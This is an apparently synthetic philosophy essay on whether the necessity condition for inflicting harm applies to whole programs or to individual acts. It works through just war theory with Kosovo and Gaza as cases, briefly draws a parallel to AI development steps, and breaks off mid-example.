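# Testing necessity: whole programs or individual acts, in war and in AI development

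## The necessity test and why its unit matters

Under the necessity condition, a person may inflict harm for a good end only if no less harmful alternative would achieve that end well enough. Philosophers and lawyers have developed this condition mainly for self-defense and war. It is usually harder to apply to a war than to a single act of self-defense, because a war consists of thousands of harmful acts. One can test the war as a whole or each act in it, and the answers may differ.

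In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces' repression of Albanians in Kosovo. RFE/RL reported in 2000 that an independent international commission had reviewed the intervention and found it illegal, because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but justified, because diplomacy had run out. The commission wrote that force "may become necessary to defend human rights", and that Kosovo was such an instance. It also thought that the tactics and rules of engagement for such force needed improvement.

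At 2:20 a.m. on April 23, during that campaign, NATO missiles hit the central studio of RTS, the Serbian state broadcaster, in the middle of Belgrade, and killed an estimated 10 to 17 people. A committee that examined the raid for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) noted that broadcasting had reportedly resumed within hours, and that NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, later said the alliance had expected Serbian television to find other ways to broadcast. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they had given no specific warning because it would have endangered the pilots, though foreign journalists apparently did have notice.

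The alternatives that matter for necessity depend on whether we are judging the campaign or the raid. For the campaign, they include further negotiation, a ground invasion, or abandoning Kosovo. For the raid, they include leaving the studio alone, hitting only the relay towers, or bombing after a clear warning. Someone can consistently believe that nothing milder than the campaign would have stopped the repression and that the people in the studio died only to take the station off the air for a few hours. The committee chose a unit in between. It treated the raid as part of an integrated attack on the Yugoslav command network that also hit radio relay towers and transformer stations. NATO had described the network as too redundant for any single strike to disable. On this view, the benefit to weigh is the damage to the network, and the hours off the air matter much less. The committee, which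 recommended no investigation, was judging whether the deaths were excessive rather than whether the attack was necessary, but it also had to choose a unit.

The *unit of assessment* is what is being tested for necessity. It can be a single act, an operation, a stage or a whole *program*, which is a series of acts directed at one goal. A *program-level test* compares the whole program with its alternatives. An *act-level test* compares one act with its alternatives and takes the rest of the program as given.

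### Necessity, proportionality and the two justifications for harm

People often confuse necessity with *proportionality*. Proportionality compares an act with doing no harm, and requires that the harm the act does not be excessive for the harm it averts. Seth Lazar's entry *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two with an example. Killing someone who threatens your life is proportionate, but it is unnecessary if you could have knocked her out. The encyclopedia's entry *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case where force is necessary but disproportionate. Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. The harm from the flamethrower would be excessive, so Victoria must put up with the slap.

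How much harm is too much depends on who suffers it. A person is *liable* to a harm if she has lost, through her own conduct, the right not to suffer it. If a man tries to murder his rival out of jealousy, the rival would not wrong him by killing him in self-defense and would owe no compensation, and the attacker would have no right to fight back. Philosophers disagree about whether liability requires blame, responsibility without blame, or merely posing the threat, but most accept that some attackers are liable.

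Harm to people who are not liable needs a different defense. A *lesser-evil justification* permits such harm because it prevents much greater harm to others. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Because the workman keeps his right not to be killed, a small net saving of lives would not justify killing him, and many people think his family has a claim to compensation.

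McMahan (2016) stresses in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* that the two justifications have very different limits. One may inflict more harm on a liable attacker than one prevents, but harm to a bystander must be significantly less than the harm prevented. Wars need both justifications because they kill enemy soldiers and also civilians who live near the target. The people in the Belgrade studio were civilians, so unless their work had made them liable, only a lesser-evil justification could justify killing them.

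### Lazar's analysis

The ordinary idea of necessity needs considerable revision. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the fullest attempt at this, starts from the common view that a defensive harm is necessary if and only if Defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less harm on Attacker. If Defender can save his life by breaking Attacker's leg, he may not kill her.

This leaves out everyone but Attacker. Suppose Defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or the leg, with equal injury to her, but the shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. He should obviously aim at the arm. Proportionality does not always explain why. If Defender were also protecting nine other people, some risk to the bystander might be proportionate, but it would still be pointless when shooting Attacker in the arm would also stop her.

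So all the harms count, though not equally. Suppose the shot at the leg would do slightly less total harm to Attacker and the bystander combined. Defender should still aim at the arm, because Attacker created the danger and the bystander did not. Lazar therefore replaces harm with *morally weighted harm*, which counts harm more or less heavily depending on who suffers it and how it is caused. The weighting also explains why a victim may push a culpable attacker off a ledge and break the attacker's leg, even if the victim could have jumped and broken only his own arm. McMahan makes the same correction with a starker case. Soldiers can save ten innocent people either by killing the two culpable attackers or by a method that kills one bystander and leaves the attackers unhurt. The second method kills fewer people, but choosing it would clearly be wrong.

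The test must also account for what Defender knows. Suppose he shoots and kills his attacker, with no way of knowing that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. Judged on all the facts, the killing was unnecessary. But by that standard so is nearly every killing in self-defense, because a shot at some exact spot and angle would almost always have disabled the attacker without killing her. A test that strict would forbid practically all lethal defense, which Lazar calls a very short route to pacifism. Lazar instead asks what a reasonable person with Defender's evidence would judge, and he counts risks of harm rather than the harm that happens to result. A defender who throws a grenade beside a bystander when a rifle shot would do fails the test even if, by luck, nobody dies.

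The last repair changes the structure of the test. Every earlier version compares options that all avert the threat, but real options differ in how likely they are to work. Say Defender has a 0.9 chance of survival if he shoots Attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance if he tries to disarm her, which would break one of her ribs. If the rule is to choose the least harmful way of possibly averting the threat, he must try to disarm her, even if his chance of survival that way were only 0.1, because the rule gives no weight to how likely he is to survive.

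A threshold doesn't help. It would let Defender take whichever proportionate option gives him the best chance, and require the least harmful option only among those that do equally well. If the chance of success for disarming her rose to 0.85, shooting would still be five percentage points more likely to succeed, so the rule would let him kill her instead of breaking her rib. Widening "equally well" to "about equally well" leads to the same kind of counterexample at the new threshold.

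Lazar concludes that no threshold works and that one has to compare the options two at a time, considering both the harm they risk and the harm they can be expected to avert. A harm is necessary if and only if, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra harm it can be expected to avert from the victims justifies the extra morally weighted harm it risks, given the evidence a reasonable person in Defender's place would have. In the example, the necessity of killing Attacker depends on whether an additional 0.4 chance of saving Defender's life justifies killing her instead of breaking her rib. At 0.85, it depends on whether an additional 0.05 chance does.

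McMahan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his example, soldiers can save 100 civilians with 99 percent probability by killing ten combatants who are fighting for an unjust cause, or with certainty by a method that kills two bystanders. He thinks the first option is morally better, even though it kills more people and kills them intentionally, because a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of success does not justify killing two innocent people.

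### The numbers

Lazar writes each option as the pair [harm inflicted, harm averted]. Both figures are already morally weighted and adjusted for risk, and any injury Defender suffers in the process goes into the second figure.

Option [11, 10] inflicts one more unit of harm than [10, 10] and averts no more. That extra unit serves no purpose, so the option fails, even on the ordinary idea of necessity. Option [15, 14] averts four more units than [10, 10] but inflicts five more to do so. One unit is still superfluous, so this option fails for the same reason.

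The arithmetic behind both verdicts is the *one-for-one rule*: extra harm is justified only if it averts at least as much extra harm. For a more harmful option [i₁, a₁] and a less harmful one [i₂, a₂], the more harmful one passes only if

i₁ − i₂ ≤ a₁ − a₂.

This is a simplification, and it moves the difficulty into setting the weights. Nobody thinks a bystander's life counts the same as the life of the person a defender is trying to save. The rule can be one-for-one only because the weights already make the harm to the bystander a larger number. Lazar offers no formula for the weights, and he says that such precision is never available in practice. The numbers show how verdicts relate to one another once someone has set the weights.

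Lazar describes a case that shows how the rule works. Defender can do nothing, disarm Attacker, breaking her arm, behead her with a sword, or shoot her. Beheading and shooting would harm her equally. Shooting is the most likely to succeed, and disarming and beheading have the same, lower chance. The figures below fit Lazar's description, but he gives none himself.

| Option | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with disarming |
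|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Disarm | 3 | 9 | 3 extra to avert 9: passes | – |
| Behead | 8 | 9 | 8 extra to avert 9: passes | 5 extra to avert 0: fails |
| Shoot | 8 | 15 | 8 extra to avert 15: passes | 5 extra to avert 6: passes |

The proportionality test compares each option with doing nothing, and all three harmful options pass. The necessity test also compares the harmful options with one another, and beheading fails that comparison. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Thomas Hurka describes necessity conditions as comparative versions of proportionality conditions. We judge proportionality by subtracting an act's harms from its benefits, and necessity by doing the same for every relevant alternative and comparing the results.

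Hurka and Lazar differ on which alternatives an option must beat. For Hurka, it must have a better balance than every alternative, so only shooting would qualify, with a balance of 7 against 6 for disarming. On Lazar's analysis, an option is compared only with less harmful ones, so disarming passes too, and a defender who is reluctant to kill may choose it. Lazar's version seems closer to the condition's purpose, which is to rule out superfluous harm. It would be odd to say that a defender inflicts unnecessary harm when he accepts a greater risk to himself to spare his attacker.

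### The option set

Now suppose Defender doesn't know how to disarm anyone, which removes that row from the table. The only less harmful alternative to beheading is then doing nothing, and beheading is better than that. Shooting is no less harmful than beheading, so on Lazar's analysis it does not count against it. Beheading, with the same victim and the same harm, was unnecessary when Defender could disarm but is necessary now. A verdict of necessity is always relative to an *option set*, the alternatives that the test compares.

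Proportionality differs from necessity because it always compares an act with inflicting no harm, even when that is not an available option. Lazar imagines that Attacker is about to break Defender's wrist while Defender's foot rests on a pressure pad. If Defender keeps his foot there, a dart will kill Attacker. If he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Unlike Victoria's use of the flamethrower, which fails both tests, lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because the only alternative is worse for Attacker and protects him no better. But it is disproportionate, because a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist, even though Defender has no harmless option. Lazar thinks Defender should lift his foot as the lesser evil but cannot call it justified self-defense. When a harmless option does exist, the necessity test includes it among the alternatives,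 so any act that passes is also proportionate.

Writers disagree about which alternatives belong in the set. Most agree that an alternative must be available to the agent and apparent from her evidence. They have also usually assumed that it must be another way of saving the same victims from the same threat. Recent critics reject this assumption. In one of their cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two trolleys are heading for separate groups of five people. A bystander has time to divert either the first, onto a workman, or the second, onto an empty track, but not both. It seems wrong to divert the first. Killing the workman is the only way to save those particular five, but it is not the only way to save five people. The critics infer that an option with a different but equally good end can make a harm unnecessary.

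Hurka holds that the only relevant alternatives to a war are other ways of achieving that war's benefits. The United States could have spent the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa and perhaps done more good, but he denies that this made the war unnecessary. Lazar, by contrast, is inclined in his encyclopedia entry on war to compare all the available options "bar none".

The unit of assessment strongly affects which alternatives a strike is compared with. If the aim is to take Serbian television off the air, the alternatives to a missile are other ways of doing that. If the aim is to disable a command network, they include sparing the studio and hitting another target. If the aim is to end the repression in Kosovo, they include not bombing at all, which is not an option available to people planning a single raid.

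### Necessity twice over

Just war theory, the long tradition of thought about when and how one may fight, applies the necessity test to two of these units. McMahan observes that its requirements of proportionality and necessity each appear twice, once for the resort to war and once for its conduct. On the traditional view, a war must be necessary, and so must every act of war within it.

When applied to the decision to go to war, the necessity condition is called *last resort*. The name is a little misleading, since some other option nearly always has some chance of working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is whether an alternative such as diplomacy would reduce the expected harm by enough that a state must accept a lower chance of averting the threat. This is Lazar's comparison on a larger scale. The answer also depends on which benefits one counts. Before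 the 1991 Gulf War, some governments wanted to negotiate an Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait, which would have meant concessions, perhaps over disputed islands. The United States refused to reward aggression. On Hurka's reading, the aim of deterring future aggressors made diplomacy an unacceptable substitute for war.

Within a war, the necessity test compares narrower options. Hurka explains the ban on explosive bullets on the grounds that an ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so the further injury gains nothing. In the Kosovo campaign, NATO's pilots flew only above 15,000 feet, which kept them out of reach of antiaircraft fire but made them somewhat less accurate. Applying the test to individual acts means weighing the pilots' added safety against the added danger to people on the ground. Lazar goes further than the traditional list and argues that those who fight together must satisfy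 necessity for their campaign as a whole.

AI development raises the same choice of unit. Several companies aim to build *general AI*, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and they approach it through many separate steps. A *training run* is one continuous process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data or tasks. A *scale-up* means training the next model with much more computing power or data than the last. A *deployment* is the release of a trained model for use by the public or inside the company.

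One can ask whether developers need to build general AI to get the benefits they expect, given alternatives such as specialized systems, a slower pace or not building it. One can also take the undertaking as given and ask whether a less dangerous version of each training run, scale-up and deployment would do well enough. The question is which of these tests a developer has to pass, and whether passing one excuses it from the other.

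## Whether a verdict on the whole carries over to its parts

If a war passes the necessity test when compared with enough alternatives, its operations need no separate check. But a war can fail the test even if each of its operations passes a careful check.

We can treat a program as a list of acts, each of which someone could have done differently or left out. Changing one or more of these acts gives a rival program. Like a single option, each program can be described by a pair such as [10, 10], which gives the total harm it inflicts and the total harm it averts. Both figures are morally weighted and adjusted for risk, as they are for a single option.

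Call the two totals for a program P I(P) and A(P). Under the one-for-one rule, P passes against a less harmful rival Q only if

I(P) − I(Q) ≤ A(P) − A(Q).

The act-level test applies to one act on the list, with the others held fixed. The act passes if doing it as planned, instead of in some less harmful way, averts at least as much extra harm as it inflicts.

### From the whole to each part

Suppose P passes against every less harmful rival, including the rivals that change only one act. Replacing any one act in P with an alternative that would lower the total harm gives such a rival, Q. With the other acts fixed, the original act inflicts I(P) − I(Q) more harm than its alternative and averts A(P) − A(Q) more. P passes against Q, so the extra harm inflicted is no greater than the extra harm averted, and the act passes against its alternative. This holds for every act and every such alternative,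 so every act in P passes.

The proof is short because each act-level comparison is also a program-level comparison. For the same reason, it doesn't depend on the one-for-one rule. Under any standard for when extra harm is worth inflicting, the same two options get the same verdict at both levels. The proof also holds when acts help or hinder one another, since it uses only totals.

It follows that a single unnecessary act is enough to make a program fail the necessity test, because "the program" here means the full list of what the army did. Suppose an army fights a war to stop a genocide, and one battery needlessly shells a farmhouse and kills the caretaker. That exact way of fighting the war fails the test, because the same war without the shelling would have been better. The war can still be necessary in the looser sense people usually mean, which is that some version of it was better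 than not fighting.

The proof assumes that the two tests differ only in how many acts they allow to vary. The alternatives compared with the program must include versions that change just one act, and both tests must count the same harms and benefits on the same evidence. In practice people often break these conditions, and then a program can pass while some of its parts fail.

### From the parts to the whole

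The reverse inference fails even when all those conditions hold. Suppose two army units surround a town from which a militia is killing people in nearby villages. Each unit can storm its side of the town or blockade it. If both storm, they overwhelm the militia. If both blockade, the militia runs out of supplies and surrenders just as quickly. If one storms while the other blockades, the assault is too weak to succeed, and in the confusion the militia brings in supplies.

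| What the units do | Harm inflicted | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Both storm | 10 | 20 |
| One storms, one blockades | 8 | 5 |
| Both blockade | 4 | 20 |

Each commander expects the other to storm. If either switched to a blockade, he would spare 2 units of harm but give up 15 units of protection for the villagers, so each act of storming passes the necessity test. Yet together they inflict 6 more units of harm than two blockades would have, without averting any more, so the pair of acts fails the test.

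Neither commander can fix this alone. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which two arrangements are stable, one is better, and neither party can move to it without the other's cooperation. If both units were already blockading, each blockade would also pass the act-level test, because a lone assault would do more harm and less good. Whatever plan is already in place tends to pass, so the test is a poor check on a plan whose parts depend on one another.

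On Lazar's version of the test, a campaign can fail even when each of its operations passes and the operations do not affect one another. Suppose a commander runs operations in two separate valleys. She carries out the first as [10, 12] when she could have chosen [5, 6]. It passes because the extra 5 units of harm avert 6 more. She carries out the second as [1, 2] when she could have chosen [3, 12]. It also passes, because Lazar compares an option only with less harmful ones, and [3, 12] is more harmful. Her campaign totals [11, 14], but the other choice in both valleys would have totaled [8, 18], inflicting less harm and averting more. She inflicted too much harm in the first valley and too little in the second, and testing each valley separately misses this because the test never fails an option for inflicting too little harm.

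Hurka's version, which requires the best balance of all the alternatives, would reject the second operation, since its balance is 1 and the alternative's is 9. If operations do not affect one another and each has the best balance available, the total is also the best available, so the inference from parts to whole is valid. The inference still fails for the two units outside the town, where storming has the better balance for each unit, given what the other is doing.

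### Comparing a war only with peace

People usually judge whether a war was necessary by comparing it with not fighting. Suppose a war consists of three operations, [10, 30], [10, 30] and [10, 12], whose effects add up to [30, 72]. The alternative is diplomacy, which inflicts nothing and averts 20. The war inflicts 30 more units of harm and averts 52 more, so it passes easily. But the third operation was unnecessary, because the army could have carried it out as [3, 12], with the same result and 7 fewer units of harm.

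This does not contradict the proof, because the comparison with diplomacy left out the rival [23, 72], the same war with a milder third operation. Comparing the third operation with canceling it would not expose the problem either, since causing 10 units of harm to avert 12 is acceptable if the only alternative is to cancel. To find the problem, someone has to know about the milder version.

The war passes against diplomacy with 22 units to spare, so it could include a great deal of pointless killing and still pass. If the third operation had inflicted 32 units of harm to avert the same 12, the war would have come to [52, 72] and would only just have passed. McMahan makes a similar point about proportionality: some acts do more good than proportionality requires of them, and this "surplus" can keep the whole war proportionate even if other acts in it are not. In the example, the first two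 operations each avert 20 more units of harm than they inflict.

It is hard to see how this surplus could justify anything to the people harmed in the third operation. The 7 extra units of harm prevented nothing, so no lesser-evil justification covers them. The lives that soldiers saved elsewhere in the war improve the total, but they are no reason to inflict this harm and have no bearing on whether these people had to suffer it.

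McMahan allows a limited inference from a war to its parts. He says it is usually impossible to work out how many lives a single act of war saved. In an earlier war in Gaza, for example, any protection for Israeli civilians came from the combined effect of destroying missile launchers and tunnels and killing militants. He therefore suggests judging the whole war once it is over and, if it was proportionate, presuming that most of the acts in it were too. The exceptions would be acts that killed civilians and contributed little or nothing to protecting anyone.

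That presumption is reasonable for proportionality but much less safe for necessity, because an act can be useful and still do far more harm than it had to. The third operation in the example contributes its full 12 units, so it would not be among McMahan's exceptions.

### Counting only one's own harm

The proof also assumed that the act-level test counts all the harm that depends on a choice, whoever inflicts it. Many people would count only the harm that the person choosing inflicts, because they think each of us is responsible for the harm we do ourselves. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar uses a case called Multiple Threats to show what goes wrong if we count this way.

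X, Y and Z are unjustly trying to kill A, B and C, respectively. Acting alone, each defender can save himself only by killing his attacker. Together, the defenders can all save themselves in three ways, which are equally likely to succeed. In *Shoot*, each kills his own attacker. In *Subdue*, they overpower all three attackers, who suffer serious injuries but live. In *Kill X*, they kill X and injure Y and Z.

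Lazar adds that A personally injures both Y and Z in Subdue but only Z in Kill X, where his contribution is just as useful. Lazar gives no numbers, but if a death counts as 10 and a serious injury as 3, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Total harm inflicted | Harm A inflicts himself |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 30 | 10 |
| Kill X | 16 | 3 |
| Subdue | 9 | 6 |

The three should clearly choose Subdue. But if A counts only the harm he does himself, he has to insist on Kill X, which halves that harm but kills X. Subdue therefore passes as a whole even though A's part in it fails. The proof fails here because moving from Kill X to Subdue lowers the total harm by 7 but raises A's share by 3, so the two tests no longer measure the same thing.

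Lazar argues that people who act together should put aside what the philosophers Philip Pettit and David Schweikard call their "personal bookkeeping". He argues the same about groups within a larger group, such as three platoons in an artillery company. A platoon that leaves the worst work to others to keep its record clean may make the whole company's operation more harmful.

One could repair the act-level test by having A count the total harm, given what he expects the others to do. Lazar accepts that this gives the right answer, but he thinks it gives up the view he is arguing against, McMahan's view that exactly the same principles govern killing in war and individual self-defense. In ordinary self-defense, an act passes because of the harm the defender does and prevents, whereas A's act would now pass because of the plan it belongs to. The repair makes the proof work again whether or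 not it is compatible with McMahan's view.

The reverse inference, from the parts to the whole, still fails. Suppose each defender reasonably believes that the other two are going to shoot. Each then has to kill or die, so each passes the necessity test by shooting, on either way of counting. Three attackers die, though none had to. Lazar says that the defenders have acted wrongly as a group, provided they form the kind of group that can have duties, as he thinks armies do. He infers that members of such a group have a stronger duty to coordinate than any held by people who happen to be in the same place. The commanders outside the town would have the same duty. Their fault, if they have one, is that they didn't talk to each other, and we would miss it if we tested each assault on its own.

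The case also shows why the two tests need to use the same evidence. If A and B have good reason to think that all three will cooperate, and C does not, C may pass the necessity test by shooting, while A and B would fail it by doing the same. In an army, headquarters and a platoon rarely know the same things. Lazar leaves open whether a group's evidence is what its best-informed member knows, what its members know collectively, or what a typical member knows. The answer could decide whether an operation was necessary, because an alternative known only to an intelligence officer counts as available on the first two views but perhaps not on the third.

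### Does proportionality add up?

Proportionality looks simpler than necessity, because it always compares an act with doing no harm. In a footnote, Lazar gives a further difference between the two conditions. If every act in a campaign is proportionate, he writes, the campaign must be too, but the same is not true of necessity. He seems to be right about proportionality, since if no act inflicts more harm than it averts, the acts together cannot either. The surplus that McMahan describes does not contradict this, because it shows only that a proportionate war can contain disproportionate acts.

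Tomlin (2020), in *Proportionality in War*, argues that on the revisionist view of just war theory, a war can be disproportionate even if every act in it is proportionate, and proportionate even if every act in it is disproportionate. Revisionists, of whom McMahan is the best known, hold that the moral rules for killing in war are the same as those for killing anywhere else. An act of war therefore needs a good effect to justify the harm it does, and military advantage for an unjust side does not count as one. Tomlin concludes that revisionists must change their account of proportionality and explores several ways of doing so.

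McMahan had written that proportionate acts "would seem to guarantee" a proportionate war, and in a note he described Tomlin's exceptions, which he knew from an unpublished draft. A war of proportionate acts can be disproportionate when the harms necessary for victory are overdetermined, meaning more than one cause would have been enough to produce them. The opposite case relies on widely accepted assumptions in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

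When harm is overdetermined, each act can be proportionate even though the acts together are not. In a made-up example, two raids on enemy positions would each wreck the pumping station that supplies a town with water, causing 10 units of harm to the people there. Wrecking it twice would do no further harm. Each raid would also avert 3 units of harm by destroying a different gun. Given that the other raid will go ahead, each one adds no harm and averts 3 units, so it is proportionate. Together the raids cause 10 units of harm and avert only 6, so they are disproportionate.

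Lazar's footnote is true when the total harm can be divided among the acts with nothing left over. Here, each raid adds zero harm, but the total is 10. One could instead attribute the full 10 to each raid, since either would have been enough to wreck the station. Both raids would then be disproportionate, but the attributed harm would add up to 20, twice what the town suffered. To judge whether the parts are proportionate, we first need a rule for dividing harm that several acts cause together, and we can't derive that rule from the figures.

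Redundant attacks can produce the opposite pattern without relying on population ethics. Suppose any two of three strikes would win a war and avert 40 units of harm, and each strike inflicts 5. Given the other two, each strike averts nothing and is therefore disproportionate. Together the three come to [15, 40], which is proportionate, but they are unnecessary because two strikes would achieve the same result at [10, 40]. The proof about necessity implies this result, since if an act fails the necessity test with the rest held fixed, the whole program fails when compared with the same program minus that act. The same does not hold for proportionality, because assessing it does not involve comparing the program with a smaller version of itself.

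In *Proportionality*, Biggar concludes from the Battle of the Somme that the proportionality of an operation depends on the moral standing of the larger war. If that is right, one cannot judge the operations first and then add up the results, because judging each operation already requires judging the war.

### The dispute over Gaza

Critics of Israel's war in Gaza have tested the necessity of both the war and the way Israel fought it. On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed 695 Israeli civilians, 373 members of the security forces and 71 foreigners, and took 251 hostages. Israel responded with a large-scale invasion.

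In *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, McMahan (2024) judges the invasion mainly as a whole. He accepts that Israel had a just cause in defending its citizens and, for the sake of argument, that it could permissibly kill five Gazan civilians for every Israeli civilian it saved, a ratio he thinks far too generous. Using Israel's own figures for the share of militants among the dead, he estimates that the first year of the war killed 24,000 civilians, a number he considers too low. To be proportionate at that ratio, the war would have had to save 4,800 Israeli civilians. Hamas had killed 27 in its four previous wars with Israel, and McMahan thinks there was almost no chance that it could have killed anything like 4,800.

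On necessity, he lists nine things Israel could have done instead of invading. Five are defensive: strengthening the border barrier, stationing many more troops behind it, improving the Iron Dome missile defenses, repairing the intelligence services, and working with Egypt to stop the smuggling of missile parts. The rest are wider measures, such as bringing in peacekeepers, lifting the blockade of Gaza, and working toward a Palestinian state. He argues that even the first few would have protected Israelis better than the war did, though he admits he cannot prove this.

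McMahan also separately judges the June 2024 operation in which Israeli forces rescued four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp. On his assumptions, they killed about 37 civilians and wounded 100 for each hostage they freed. He calls this disproportionate and adds that there were other ways to seek the hostages' release. He is comparing the rescue with its own alternatives, so someone could accept or reject his argument whether or not they thought the invasion was justified.

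Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza*, objects that McMahan's method relies on speculation about what would have happened otherwise, and that the defensive measures might have looked like weakness and invited further attacks. He thinks McMahan's standard would rule out nearly every war, since a country that fights almost always loses more lives than it would by doing nothing, and makes new enemies. He also thinks McMahan counts too few benefits and should include deterrence, sovereignty and long-term security. Britain, he argues, had good reason to fight Nazi Germany even if Hitler mainly wanted political control and had no particular wish to kill British civilians. Lucas also holds that war is a collective enterprise, which one cannot judge by analogy with individuals defending themselves.

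The complaint about speculation is weak. As McMahan (2025) replies in *Israel's War Against Gazans*, a necessity test consists of claims about what would happen under the alternatives, and Lucas makes such a claim himself when he predicts that restraint would look like weakness. McMahan was also comparing the war with a specific set of defenses, which other countries at war may not have had, rather than with inaction. Lucas's objection about the benefits is stronger. McMahan agrees that saving lives is not the only benefit that counts and says he should have made this clearer, but he doubts that the others could outweigh the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians, along with the injuries, bereavement and destruction.

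Deterrence shows why it matters whether we test the necessity of a whole war or of its individual operations. Lucas says that the operations that demonstrably restored deterrence were precise ones with few or no civilian casualties, such as the 2024 attacks on electronic devices in Lebanon and the killing of senior Hamas and Hezbollah leaders. If so, the deterrence counts in favor of Israel's military action as a whole, but it cannot show that bombarding Gaza's cities was necessary, because Israel could have achieved it without the bombardment. To defend the invasion on the grounds of deterrence, Lucas would need to argue that the invasion itself deterred people.

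The argument about the whole war has continued. In *A Reply to Statman's Defense of Israel's War in Gaza*, McMahan (2025) answers objections to his views on necessity and proportionality. In *Peace in Gaza*, McMahan (2026) responds to Quassim Cassam's claim that Israel's only viable strategy is to fight on until it crushes Hamas.

Milburn (2026), in *The Operational Case Against Israel’s Gaza Campaign*, instead takes Israel's stated aims of recovering the hostages and dismantling Hamas as given and asks whether they required destruction on such a scale. He is a retired US Marine officer who commanded a special operations task force in the campaign to retake Mosul from the Islamic State. His alternatives are other ways of fighting. He would have used surveillance, cordons, targeted raids and negotiated exchanges to recover hostages. He would have separated Hamas from the population by moving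 civilians in stages into guarded zones along the coast and screening them on the way in. He recommends mapping, sensors and specialized engineers to deal with tunnels, and interception and precise strikes on launch teams to counter rockets.

Milburn claims that these methods would have done less harm and worked better. If he is right, the methods Israel used were worse in both respects, and no one has to decide how much extra harm to Gazans would be justified to spare Israelis a given risk. But this is one officer's judgment about a plan that nobody tried. He concedes that separating civilians from fighters under fire is among the hardest problems in urban warfare, and Gaza had 2.3 million people. Moving them into guarded zones would also have been a serious harm, which has to be counted in the total for his plan. His case seems strongest on the hostages, since heavily bombing the buildings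 and tunnels where people are being held is an obviously dangerous way to get them back alive.

Either McMahan or Milburn could be right even if the other is wrong. Perhaps Israel should have stayed behind a stronger border, although its army fought in the least harmful way an invasion allowed. Or perhaps no defensive measure would have been enough, and Israel had to invade but could have done so with far less destruction. In the second case, by the proof, the war Israel actually fought was unnecessary even though some war was necessary. One can therefore judge the war Israel fought unnecessary without settling the dispute between McMahan and Lucas.

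Checking each strike separately might not have revealed the problem Milburn describes. He says that defenders of the campaign cite the low average number of civilian deaths per munition. He answers that a low average over tens of thousands of strikes still adds up to a very high total, and that it does not show whether the targets were well chosen. He also describes how the army's methods reinforced one another. Because the army never controlled where civilians went, its units worked among people moving unpredictably and relied more on heavy fire to protect themselves. The rubble then hid launch teams and made targets harder to identify. A commander there might truthfully have said that, given what the rest of the army was doing, no milder option would have worked.

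## Benefits that exist only because the larger course was chosen

An officer who orders an artillery strike to save his platoon is usually preventing deaths, and a test of whether the strike is necessary has to count the lives it would save. But his soldiers are in danger only because their government sent them to war.

In his entry on war for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar argues that saving soldiers whom the war itself endangers cannot help to justify the war. Within a war, an operation can pass the necessity test simply because it saves some of the soldiers. But leaders deciding whether to go to war must count the danger to their soldiers against it, and ask whether the war will achieve enough to justify that danger. They cannot then count the army's protection of its own soldiers as a benefit. If they could, a government could improve the case for a war by planning to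 put more soldiers in danger and then rescuing them.

Saving the platoon is a *program-dependent benefit*, one that exists only because someone undertook the program. Such benefits are another reason one cannot add up the verdicts on individual acts to reach a verdict on the whole program. Suppose an enemy is about to do 20 units of harm in a border district, and an army can prevent it with an assault that inflicts 15. Once the army arrives, the enemy will shell its three camps. For each camp, destroying the guns aimed at it inflicts 5 units of harm and averts 8.

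| Operation | Harm inflicted | Harm averted, taking the war as given | Harm averted, compared with not fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Three strikes on the guns | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 44 | 20 |

Compared with not fighting, the war inflicts 30 units of harm to avert 20, so it fails. The sum of the operations, [30, 44], makes it look justified because it includes 24 units of averted harm from the shelling of the army's camps, which nobody would have shelled if the army had stayed at home. Each operation does avert more harm than it inflicts, and leaving out the strikes would make things worse, because the army would then suffer 24 units of harm to prevent 20. The mistake was the decision to fight, which an officer who reviews the operations one at a time never examines. A correct total counts the 24 units of danger against that decision.

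The example is also an exception to Lazar's earlier claim, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, that a campaign made up of proportionate acts must itself be proportionate. His encyclopedia entry explains that this can happen because a war is compared with not fighting at all, while an operation is compared with continuing the war without it.

Program-dependent benefits include more than lives saved. Lazar notes that soldiers' oaths give them some reason to carry out an operation. But a political leader cannot count the fulfillment of those oaths toward making a war proportionate, because fighting fulfills them only if the leader orders it. Leaders also often say that a country must fight on so that its dead will not have died in vain. McMahan argues in *Proportionality and Time* (2015) that victory can partly redeem earlier sacrifices. But before a war starts there are no dead to redeem,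 so this cannot be a reason to start it. He suggests that the possibility of redemption may even make starting a war harder to justify.

Some benefits depend only partly on the choice of the larger course. Soldiers who defend themselves also preserve their ability to protect civilians, as McMahan points out. If a strike saves a platoon that goes on to save a village, the soldiers' lives do not count in favor of the war, but the villagers' lives do, provided that nobody has already counted them among the benefits of a later operation.

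### A rescue that endangers the rescuers

McMahan describes a case in which the same lives count at one time but not at another. Soldiers can save 100 of their fellow citizens, but only in a way that kills 20 innocent bystanders. He stipulates that killing a bystander as a side effect is permissible only if it saves at least five people, so 20 deaths is the most that saving the 100 can justify. If the soldiers go in, the enemy will kill ten of them unless they defend themselves, and defending themselves would kill two more bystanders.

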